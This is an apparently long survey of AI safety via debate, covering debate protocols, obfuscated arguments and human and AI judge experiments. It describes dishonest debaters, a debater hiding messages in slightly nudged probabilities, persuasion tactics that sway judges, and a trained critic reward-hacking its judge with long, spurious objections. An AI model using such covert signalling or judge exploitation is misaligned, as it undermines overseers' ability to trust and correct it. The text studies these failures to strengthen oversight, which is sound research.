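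Barnes and Christiano also changed the scoring for debaters who state probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. A judge who simply picks the better answer will prefer the dishonest debater whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The dishonest debater then gains a little in 98% of cases and loses more than 260 times as much in the other 2%, so exaggerating lowers their average score.

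### Writing out the whole argument

In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which removes recursion. Alice writes out every step of her argument in a form a person could judge. Bob reads it and either accepts it or points to one step he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step, and whoever is right about it wins.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of an AI system that reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The system has to make many judgements, such as whether a study has clear methodological flaws. For each one, Alice writes down what she thinks a human expert would say, and the expert has to answer only the question that Bob disputes.

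If the written argument has *T* steps, the honest debater needs computing time of about *T* log *T*, however much the opponent uses. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*. An obfuscated argument fails here because Bob can check every step himself. AI debate rests on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and under these conditions that premise has been proved.

The drawback is that Alice has to write out her full argument. If she has written a large computer program, she must document how and why each part works in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. For some tasks, the full argument might be about as long as all the text the model was trained on, even though the model has learned shortcuts that take far fewer steps.

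Human judgement also varies, so the full version of the protocol works with probabilities. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) set it out step by step in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. Alice estimates how likely a "yes" is at each step, and Bob can stop the debate if he thinks an estimate is wrong. The judge then collects many fresh answers to the disputed question and compares their average with Alice's estimate. The number of answers needed doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but with the constants in the proof it is about 20 million even when the conclusion is not very sensitive to any single step. A practical version would use far fewer answers but would not have the same guarantee.

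A judge who can trust the answers needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a computation made up of simple logical operations, each with two inputs and one output. Alice writes down the output of every operation, and Bob gives the number of an operation whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. For a million operations, the judge reads 23 bits (yes-or-no values), 20 for the number Bob gives and three for that operation's inputs and output. For a billion operations, the judge would read 33. The judge can't do much better, because any question whose answer depends on a million separate bits requires reading at least 20.

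The same paper proves that this kind of saving is possible for every problem that debate can settle in theory. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. This assumption hardly matters for a million operations, since Bob can recheck them all. For the hardest problems, it means that Bob always knows where the error is, which he doesn't know in an obfuscated argument.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also describes an attempt to keep recursion by testing whether Alice could know what she claims. In the RSA-2048 debate, Bob could choose two primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. If the copy can't find its factors, Alice probably couldn't have known where the factors of RSA-2048 were either. A commenter objected that the copy could answer "I don't know". The reply conceded that the test would require showing that the two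 problems are equally hard for Alice, and that nobody knew how to make this idea precise in a useful way.

### Letting the doubter be unsure

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. It keeps recursion but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the true answer is yes.
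2. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely each of them is to be true, alone and in combination.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for that sub-claim, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice gains points when she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points when she is wrong. Bob's score is always the opposite of hers. Until the last round, her score depends on whether Bob's estimates agree with each other. If he calls a claim unlikely and then says that everything needed to establish it is nearly certain, Alice can point out that his first estimate was too low. In the last round, the judge compares Bob's estimate with a human verdict.

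Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1 points, and the other time she loses 0.9 points. Her average gain is zero, and she would do no better by saying that 90% is too high. Alice has to show that Bob's doubts are wrong, so Bob wins if neither debater can locate a flaw.

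However, Bob can say the same about a sound argument. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true, and Alice knows it. Bob can still insist that exactly one is false, give each a 90% chance of being true, and conclude that her claim is certainly wrong. These estimates are consistent with each other, and although he is off by 100 percentage points on the conclusion, he is off by only 10 on any sub-claim that Alice picks. If she has to divide that sub-claim in the same way, his error shrinks to 1 point, and then to 0.1 after another round, so his estimate is almost right by the time a person checks it.

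Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by increasing the rewards each round and requiring Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable (rho-stable) if changing the probability of every sub-claim by at most some small amount changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ times that amount. The argument with ten necessary parts has a ρ of 10, because lowering the probability of each part by 10 points can lower the conclusion's probability by 100 points. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ per round, so they keep up with Bob's shrinking error only if the argument is at least as stable as the rules assume.

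If Alice has a stable argument and knows whether each of its sub-claims is true, being honest guarantees her a minimum average reward, whatever Bob does. If she often lies, a Bob with somewhat more computing power than she has can push her average below that minimum, even if her arguments are obfuscated. She needs only one stable argument for her claim, and training would reward her for finding it.

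These guarantees have several limits. In the proof, each sub-claim that Alice adds to a round multiplies the computing power Bob needs by at least eight, so ten sub-claims multiply it by at least a billion. The guarantees also hold on average over many questions, and don't protect the judge on any particular one. For example, with a ρ of 4 and five levels, the theorem guarantees that a fully trained Alice answers at least 95% of questions correctly, provided that she has a stable argument, and knows all its parts, on all but about one question in 400,000.

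The proof also shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not how to build him. It constructs his strategy by gradually correcting his estimates, and each correction requires knowing the true answers. Developers would be using debate because they don't know those answers, so they would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar strategy.

The main theorem in the original version was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake, joined the paper as co-authors and corrected it in July 2026. The old definition of stability used conditional probabilities, the probability of one sub-claim given what is known about others. The corrected definition applies to each sub-claim separately. In the argument with ten necessary parts, Bob's doubts lower the probability of each sub-claim by only 10 points, but if he learns that nine are true, he becomes certain that the tenth is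 false. Under the old definition, this is a very large doubt, but under the corrected one it is small enough that Alice's argument has to survive it.

### Random checks of sturdy arguments

In October 2026, Brown-Cohen and the three researchers who had found the mistake published another protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice again divides her claim into sub-claims, but this time she says which are true. Bob then calculates whether a small number of errors could overturn her conclusion. If so, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues with that one until a person checks the last sub-claim.

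In the earlier example, a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it. If the claim is false and Alice says that two thirds of the papers support it, checking one randomly chosen paper that she cites has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error. If she says that only 50 support it, the chance may still be only 1 in 50.

Fractional block sensitivity, written as ρ, measures this. In simple cases, it is one divided by the smallest chance that a random check finds an error when the conclusion is false.

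| What Alice says | Errors needed to overturn it | Smallest chance of finding one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers support the claim | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 of 99 do | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 of 99 do | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 of 99 do | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| All 99 steps of a proof are correct | 1 | 1% | 99 |

Some sub-claims may matter more than others, so the general definition uses weights. Bob weights the sub-claims so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least one. He makes the total weight of all the sub-claims as small as possible, and this total is ρ. With 66 papers, where it takes 17 errors to overturn the claim, he gives each paper a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17. He then picks one sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim. ρ equals the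 number that measures stability in the corrected version of prover-estimator debate.

Bob has to be lucky at every level, so his chance of following an error all the way down is at least 1 in ρ^*d* in a debate with *d* levels. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, and repeating the debate about 3,100 times would catch a false claim 95% of the time. If each claim had 99 sub-claims, that would be far fewer repetitions than the number of final claims to check in the complete argument, which is about 9.5 billion. With a ρ of 50, catching the error would take hundreds of millions of repetitions.

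The paper's limit, described earlier, on what a judge can learn from a few questions also means that no other rules could do much better. If every division of the argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, being right 95% of the time takes at least 0.9 × ρ^*d* questions to human judges, or about 920 in this example. Some proof techniques in computer science avoid such limits by looking inside the judge's procedure, but the paper calls it implausible that anyone could do this with people.

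This protocol has two advantages over prover-estimator debate: it works on each question, and following the rules honestly is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The second should also make training easier. Bob only has to judge how the sub-claims fit together, not which of them are true. Alice still needs to know the answer to each one, even if she is honest.

### Why sound arguments lose

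The last two protocols deliberately let the doubter win undecided cases. In prover-estimator debate, a fragile argument loses because Alice can't show that Bob's doubts are unreasonable. In the October protocol, it loses before anyone considers whether it is true. A correct argument with 99 necessary steps loses under both, unless the developers set ρ so high that the debate requires a great deal of computation.

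Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that rejecting fragile arguments is the safer choice. Their rules can't distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones, so they have to reject both or accept both, and accepting a false one could be dangerous. They also think people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise human judgements. If a person is only about 95% reliable on each step, a chain of 99 steps shouldn't convince them in any case. They suggest using computer-checkable proofs for mathematics and debate for claims that rest on scientific evidence.

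A claimant can often make a case sturdier, too. Suppose a conclusion rests on three experiments, and Alice says that all three are right. If the conclusion holds only when all three are right, ρ is 3, but if it holds whenever at least two are, ρ is 1.5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a large program, for which they expect Alice to provide so many tests that the code probably works even if Bob doubts each one. It seems reasonable to require claimants to support a claim in several independent ways, as good scientists already try to do.

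The case against these rules comes from the physics debates, where even the honest arguments were long and fragile. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a final step to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect. If they are also right that many important decisions have no robust argument for them, an honest AI system would lose many debates about things it knows.

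The rules also solve only part of the original problem. Rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated stops the liar, but it doesn't help someone who has no better argument for a true claim.

It is also not always possible to add redundancy. "This program has no hidden back door" is false if a single line contains one, and almost any number of ordinary tests would miss a back door that opens only for one secret password. Many claims about safety are likewise true only if nothing in a large system is wrong. An honest developer who can show that the program does what it should may still be unable to show that it never does anything else.

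Rejecting a claim is also safe only if it is safe to act as though nobody had made it. It usually is when an AI system proposes a risky plan, because people can decline. But suppose the system correctly warns that a plan already under way will fail, and its argument has 99 necessary steps. Under the same rules, the warning would be rejected and the plan would go ahead. The tobacco and aspirin companies benefited from a similar default. Before using such rules, developers would have to decide whether wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a claim is worse for each kind of question, much as a court does when it sets a standard of proof.

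### Penalties for invented objections

If the doubter wins undecided cases, it becomes more important to discourage bad objections. The 2019 rules already discouraged them to some extent. When Bob objected, Alice could either concede the objection, which then became part of her argument, or challenge it. If she challenged it, the next round could be about whether the objection was good, and whoever won that round won the entire debate.

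This makes the one-flaw rule work against the doubter. A bad objection carries no penalty in a Gish gallop, but here Bob could lose the debate over any objection that Alice challenges. But this protection depends on who chooses which objection to pursue. In their tests, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose, to make the debate as hard as possible for the honest one. Someone using a Gish gallop could then raise twelve objections and pursue only the best.

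Another approach is to have a second model check the critic's objections. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* mentions that Shao and colleagues (2025) used such a method in large-scale training for mathematical reasoning. The second check is useful because a critic rewarded only for rejecting bad proofs can succeed with invented reasons. Without it, nobody would notice if the critic rejected a bad proof by objecting to the wrong line.

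The size of the penalty determines how sure a critic has to be before objecting. If a confirmed flaw earns one point and an invented one loses one point, objecting raises the critic's expected score when it is more than 50% sure. If an invented flaw loses nine points, the critic should stay silent unless it is more than 90% sure.

A heavy penalty would therefore keep an honest doubter from objecting to an obfuscated argument. Bob may be certain that one of 1,024 claims is false, but he is less than 0.1% sure about any particular one. Prover-estimator debate handles this better because Bob can give each claim a small chance of being false. If he gives a true claim a 99.9% chance of being true, he loses almost nothing, while he would lose a thousand times as much by calling it false.

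Checking a critic should also be easier when the objection is specific. If a critic says that line 14 of a proof doesn't follow from line 13, the second model has to read only those two lines, whereas somebody has to look for data to check an objection that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. A second model that shares the critic's misconceptions may approve wrong objections, so it can't entirely replace human judgement or a formal proof.

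### What a correct verdict leaves open

Even if the right side always won, a debater could influence what else the judge comes to believe. In an example from Holland and colleagues, Alice correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but she chooses evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody has asked her about. Similarly, an AI system might honestly win a debate about whether a vaccine prevents deaths while choosing true facts that leave the judge worried about its side effects. A propagandist who passes on only genuine studies influences people in the same way, by choosing which ones to pass on.

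Holland and colleagues illustrate this with a search problem. A program has to find any marked entry in a long list, and one half of the list contains three times as many marked entries as the other. A random search always ends with a correct answer, but 75% of the time the answer comes from the half with more marked entries. Anyone who sees the answer therefore also gets evidence about which half has more, which they didn't ask for. If the program is allowed to choose where to look first, it can use its correct answers to send a message of its own.

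They then prove that something similar can happen in doubly-efficient debate. Alice has to state a probability at every step, and Bob can't object to tiny errors because his own estimates aren't perfect. She can nudge every probability slightly up to send one message or slightly down to send another. If the nudges are small enough, her chance of winning changes by less than two percentage points, but the information they carry adds up over a long debate. With the strict limits used in the proof, this could take millions of steps, but the protocol is meant for very long arguments.

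Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob object to a persistent bias as well as to a single bad estimate. If he looks at the last 100 steps together, he can detect a bias about ten times smaller than he could in one step. They prove that under this rule an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice whose messages have a detectable bias wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to check the whole series of steps instead of one, and biases below the new limit still go undetected. The method also wouldn't help with the bridge, where Alice's evidence is accurate and the problem is which evidence she chose.

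### Tests on real models

Most of these results are purely mathematical. The papers on prover-estimator debate, the October protocol, the number of bits a judge must read, and the hidden messages report no experiments with language models. Barnes and Christiano developed their rules with human debaters.

The closest test of prover-estimator debate is Guan and Hou's, described earlier, in which very small models failed to learn to argue truthfully. Checking the critic has been used much more, though mainly in mathematics, where it is unusually easy to tell whether an objection is right.

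Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that experiments give the two debaters different jobs, with Alice proposing and defending a solution and Bob estimating where it might be wrong. Researchers could get Bob's estimates from the probabilities that a language model assigns to its possible answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest training Bob several times for each time Alice is trained, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her current tactics.

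Developers could at least notice one kind of failure. According to the theorem, if Alice's arguments are too fragile, or she doesn't know the answers to her own sub-claims, her average reward falls below a known level. Developers who saw this would know not to rely on her answers, but not which of them are wrong.

An experiment could also show how often honest claimants would lose. Researchers could take questions with known answers in law, medicine or programming, ask a strong model for the sturdiest true argument it can find, and calculate ρ at each level. If most values were around 4, the doubter's advantage would matter little. If they were closer to 50, many of the model's correct answers would be rejected under these rules.

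## Does hearing both sides from AI protect a non-expert judge?

Every set of rules for AI debate ends with a judge's decision, and most of the proofs assume that the judge is usually right. Researchers test that assumption by asking people a question, letting them hear from either one AI adviser or two opposing ones, and checking whether they reach the right answer.

In most early experiments, judges answered questions about a story they hadn't read. In 2022, debates of one or two turns didn't help them. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from the story. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that this advantage weakens when judges can read the passage themselves, so part of the benefit probably came from the quotations. Newer studies use questions where neither side has a hidden text.

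### COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the US to judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. Half held mainstream views, and the other half thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Each judge first decided whether a claim was true, such as that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus. The judge then had three rounds of discussion with either one AI adviser arguing for an assigned answer or two AI debaters arguing for opposite answers, and decided again. Judges could ask questions, but they had to rely on what the AI told them about its sources.

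Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates. Across 448 consultancies, in which the adviser was right about half the time, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. This small drop is the net result of two large changes in opposite directions.

| Judge's first answer | Adviser's answer | Sessions | Judges who were right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
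| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

Overall, right advisers raised accuracy from 62% to 84%, and wrong ones lowered it from 61% to 37%. Being right did help, since right advisers persuaded three quarters of the judges who disagreed with them and wrong ones persuaded only half. But more judges started out right than wrong, so the wrong advisers had more people to mislead.

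A single correct adviser therefore helped judges more than a debate did (84% against 70%). If judges always reacted as they did here, they would do better with one adviser if it was right more than about 70% of the time. Debate is worth having when an adviser might be wrong or dishonest fairly often and the judge can't tell when.

The lone adviser also made judges' confidence less accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.27 to 0.23, while consultancy worsened it from 0.27 to 0.34.

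The comparison between the two formats isn't entirely fair. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first, then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges were hardly more accurate at the start, but careful, practised people may benefit more from a debate. The debaters arguing for the truth also had better material, because accurate sources were easy to find and the researchers often had to search for misleading ones.

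The main results don't separate true claims from false ones. Comparing advisers who attack true claims with advisers who promote false ones would show whether it is easier to talk people out of a truth or into a falsehood.

### Unfamiliar technologies

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose topics that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and the 3D printing of human organs. Across five human experiments, 507 participants each judged one topic, and about half began with a mistaken general belief about it. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

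One question was whether the US banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or lost interest after research suggested that they weren't viable. The debater who said there was a ban pointed out that Concorde was flying passengers by 1976. The other debater had to maintain that supersonic airliners had never worked, and argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

In the main debate experiment, the accuracy of 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 people who heard a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Average confidence rose less in the debate group, from 58 to 68.

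The improvement within the debate group is fairly convincing, since 19 people changed from wrong to right and only four changed the other way. The comparison between the groups is weaker, because the debate group happened to start ten points lower and finished only nine points higher, a gap that could easily be due to chance with so few people. A final accuracy of 58% is also not much better than guessing.

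These questions come close to testing how well a doubter does, because all ten of the false general positions deny that something exists or that anyone has achieved it. Among the 45 people in the debate group who began by believing one of these denials, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%, so the denier had no overwhelming advantage. But the denial was always false, so the experiment can't separate the effect of arguing for a denial from the effect of arguing for something false. The denier also had to defend a statement of its own, such as the one about research into supersonic flight.

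Combining several people's verdicts seemed to help. Carro and colleagues put 216 individual judgments into groups of three, each from people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43% of the groups before the debate and in 63% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident members raised the final figure to 65%. In a separate experiment, discussing the question with each other after the debate left people's accuracy almost unchanged.

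### Protection without much extra correction

Both studies give enough detail to work out how many people switched from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. Each percentage in the table is a share of the people who started out right or of those who started out wrong.

| Questions and format | Right at first, wrong afterwards | Wrong at first, right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, one adviser | 31% | 46% |
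| COVID-19, debate | 15% | 45% |
| Technology, one adviser | 44% | 41% |
| Technology, debate | 11% | 35% |

In both studies, the second AI system did little or nothing for people who were wrong. It mainly helped people who were right, by making them much less likely to abandon their answer.

This makes sense because people who start out right always hear someone defend their answer in a debate, while about half of those with a single adviser hear only the case against it. People who start out wrong always hear the case for the right answer in a debate, but they also hear a defence of their mistake, and the two effects seem to roughly cancel out.

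Debate also made people less likely to change their answers at all. In the COVID-19 study, mainstream judges switched in 24% of debates and 38% of consultancies. Hearing two opposing cases may therefore protect people partly by leaving them with their initial answers. That is useful if most people start out right, but much less useful on a question that nearly everyone gets wrong.

### Tactics that move human judges

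Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether presentation can overcome this protection. For each of four detective stories with known culprits, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Neither was allowed to invent evidence. The judges, who hadn't read the stories, had to work out from the debate who was guilty.

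The researchers then rewrote only one side's arguments, using one of four tactics: extra length, technical jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring, which means placing favourable information early so that it influences how people see the rest. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect.

Across 369 participants, the tactics together moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). A debater that would otherwise win half the time would win about 59% of the time. The estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but none was statistically significant, since only a fraction of the participants saw each tactic. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so even a clear effect of length wouldn't have been due to padding alone.

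The 8.6 points are hard to generalise because of how the debates were selected. Six AI models judged each rewritten debate before any person saw it. Liu and colleagues kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side using the tactic and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary long-winded or jargon-filled arguments. It may be closer to what training would produce, because training also keeps arguments that win.

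The tactics work for either side, so an honest debater could use them too. The effects might cancel out if both sides used them equally well, but Liu and colleagues changed only one side at a time. They also had no group that judged the cases without a debate, so the study shows that debate is vulnerable to these tactics but not whether judges do better with a debate than without one.

Recognising the manipulation may help. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used a tactic, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Focusing on physical evidence may also help. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on it were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But nobody assigned participants to do either, so those who did may have been better judges or had easier cases.

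### Speaking first and speaking last

A debater who speaks last can raise an objection that nobody gets to answer. If the judge treats an unanswered objection as sound, this gives a doubter a large advantage. This happens in Kovařík and Carey's model, where a debater can reveal a problem on the final turn, when there is no time left to reveal the fix.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that an AI judge favoured the last speaker. They ran debates on 145 moral and other subjective questions, such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings of AI models. The second speaker could also reply to the first in every round, so having the last word may not explain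 the whole advantage.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people seemed to prefer the first speaker. They were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. However, each story was shown in only one order, with the culprit's accuser speaking first in two stories and second in the other two. The gap could therefore exist only because the two stories in which the accuser spoke first were easier to solve.

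Researchers can largely avoid the problem by having both debaters write their arguments for each round at the same time and then swapping the order in which judges read them, as Carro and colleagues did in their 2026 study. But then neither side can answer a new point until the following round, and new points in the last round still go unanswered. Researchers could ban new objections from the last round, much as Liu and colleagues banned new evidence from theirs.

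The 2025 experiments also bear on the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The researchers first asked each AI model for its own view on every question, then had it argue both sides. Models won more often when they defended their own view. This would favor debate if they won by arguing better, but the judge was another AI model and may well have already shared their views. It reached the same verdict in about 85% of repeated debates on the same question, whichever models were arguing.

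### AI judges that give way

Using AI debate to supervise large amounts of work would require AI models to do much of the judging. Carro and colleagues had both people and several models judge the technology debates.

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
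| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, by far the smallest model in the table, were statistically significant. Gemma's accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Most of these judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could help them little, while half of what they read was a strong case for a false answer. Rahman and colleagues had better results on COVID-19 claims. Their AI judges, instructed to take on the background and beliefs of a human participant, reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves.

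AI judges also influenced each other's verdicts. Carro and colleagues assembled panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed some of them to start with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one. After reading a debate and giving their verdicts, the judges discussed the question and answered again. In three-judge panels, outvoted judges gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time, but replaced a wrong answer with the right one 17.7% of the time. The figures for seven-judge panels were 16.5% and 8.6%.

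The outvoted judges who were right had even been slightly more confident than those who were wrong. One explanation is that the false arguments were more persuasive. Another is that the models, when instructed to hold a belief, held it more stubbornly if it was false. If so, the result reflects the set-up more than it reflects anything about falsehood.

Panels made up of different models did better. In seven-judge panels, judges who were right but outvoted switched to a wrong answer 11.1% of the time, while 27.8% of those who were wrong switched to the right one. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%. The judges also had different personas, so mixing models may not be the only reason for the gain. Forcing identical judges to agree lowered the accuracy of three-judge panels from 49% to 44%, mainly because panels with a correct majority abandoned the right answer during discussion.

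A judge can also defer to a critic without checking anything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one AI model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of five model pairings, adding the critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution and hardly changed how often it rejected a right one. These critics were free to agree, so they had no reason to object to everything.

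In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge became much less likely to check a solution once it had the critic's opinion. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, these judges summarised objections as testimony instead of verifying them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the finding suggests that anyone planning to rely on such a system should first test whether the critic knows more than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

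### What training does to the doubter

The debaters in these experiments were told to win but not trained to do so. Training gives a debater thousands of attempts to learn what a particular judge will accept.

The clearest example comes from Google DeepMind's experiment on mathematics problems. One copy of an AI model wrote a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver got 0.75 points and the critic 0.25. The critic never had to offer an answer and gained whenever the judge was unconvinced, so its role was close to purely casting doubt.

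In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem. The solver initially answered a little under two thirds of the problems correctly, so the critic must have been defeating many correct answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the critic's wins to the judge's preference for long text, and warns that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

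When objections were limited to 50–150 words, the contest became balanced and training worked. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for a model trained without a critic and 77.3% for one trained on the correct answers. The gain from debate was small, but it lasted, unlike the gain without a critic. A lasting gain matters because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

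A sound objection to a difficult proof may need more than the 150 words allowed, but the limit also counters a Gish gallop, much as limiting the number of points does. When the researchers made the judge even weaker, letting the solver reply made up for it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by contrast, replies made no measurable difference. This may be because the critics there were untrained, which left less manipulation for a reply to expose.

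*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which debate training also made the solver more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could mostly solve before training, and seem to have compensated by limiting how long it could think. The two teams therefore disagree about whether the judge remains reliable.

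A judge's random mistakes are less of a problem, because over many debates they help each side about equally. A consistent preference, such as one for longer answers, rewards the same trick every time, so training will teach debaters to use it. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026), who show that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and propose varied juries as a remedy. The results from mixed panels give this proposal some support. But a jury of any size would still reward the trick if its members shared the same weakness.

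### An experiment on doubt alone

None of these human studies tested an opponent whose only task was to create doubt. Each debater defended an answer or accused a suspect, and each judge had to choose between two options. If a judge is unsure and guesses, a doubter wins only half the time. Google DeepMind's critic only had to create doubt, but the judge was an AI model and couldn't answer "unsure" either.

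The option to decline to answer would probably matter to people. When Carro and colleagues pooled their participants' verdicts after a debate, 61% were right. Among the roughly one in four who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right. Many of the others might have declined to answer, which would count as a success for someone trying to cast doubt.

To test this, researchers could have an AI system argue for a series of claims, half of them true. One group of judges would hear no opponent, a second would hear an opponent defend the opposite claim, and a third would hear an opponent that only has to leave them unsure. A fourth group would judge the claims without any AI, to show what people already believe. All the opponents would get the same number of words and the same chance to study the subject.

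Judges would answer "true", "false" or "unsure". They could gain one point for a right answer, lose three for a wrong one and score zero for "unsure", so that choosing "true" or "false" raises their expected score only if they are more than 75% sure. The researchers could vary the penalty to see how the standard of proof affects the doubter's success. They should also word the claims so that "this exists" and "this doesn't exist" are each true half the time, to separate the effect of a claim being a denial from the effect of its being false.

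The most important result would be how often the doubter leaves judges unsure about true claims compared with false ones. If 60% of judges ended up unsure about false claims and 55% about true ones, their doubt would be almost useless as evidence, since it would be only 1.1 times as likely when the claim is false. If the figures were 60% and 15%, it would be four times as likely, and the doubter would be helping judges tell false claims from true ones.

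To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60%, researchers would need about 390 people in each of the two groups they compare, more than four times as many as in Carro and colleagues' main debate experiment. They would also need a skilled doubter. A model that is only told to sow doubt might do it badly and make people seem harder to confuse than they are, so the researchers should generate many objections and test which ones work before showing any to the real judges.
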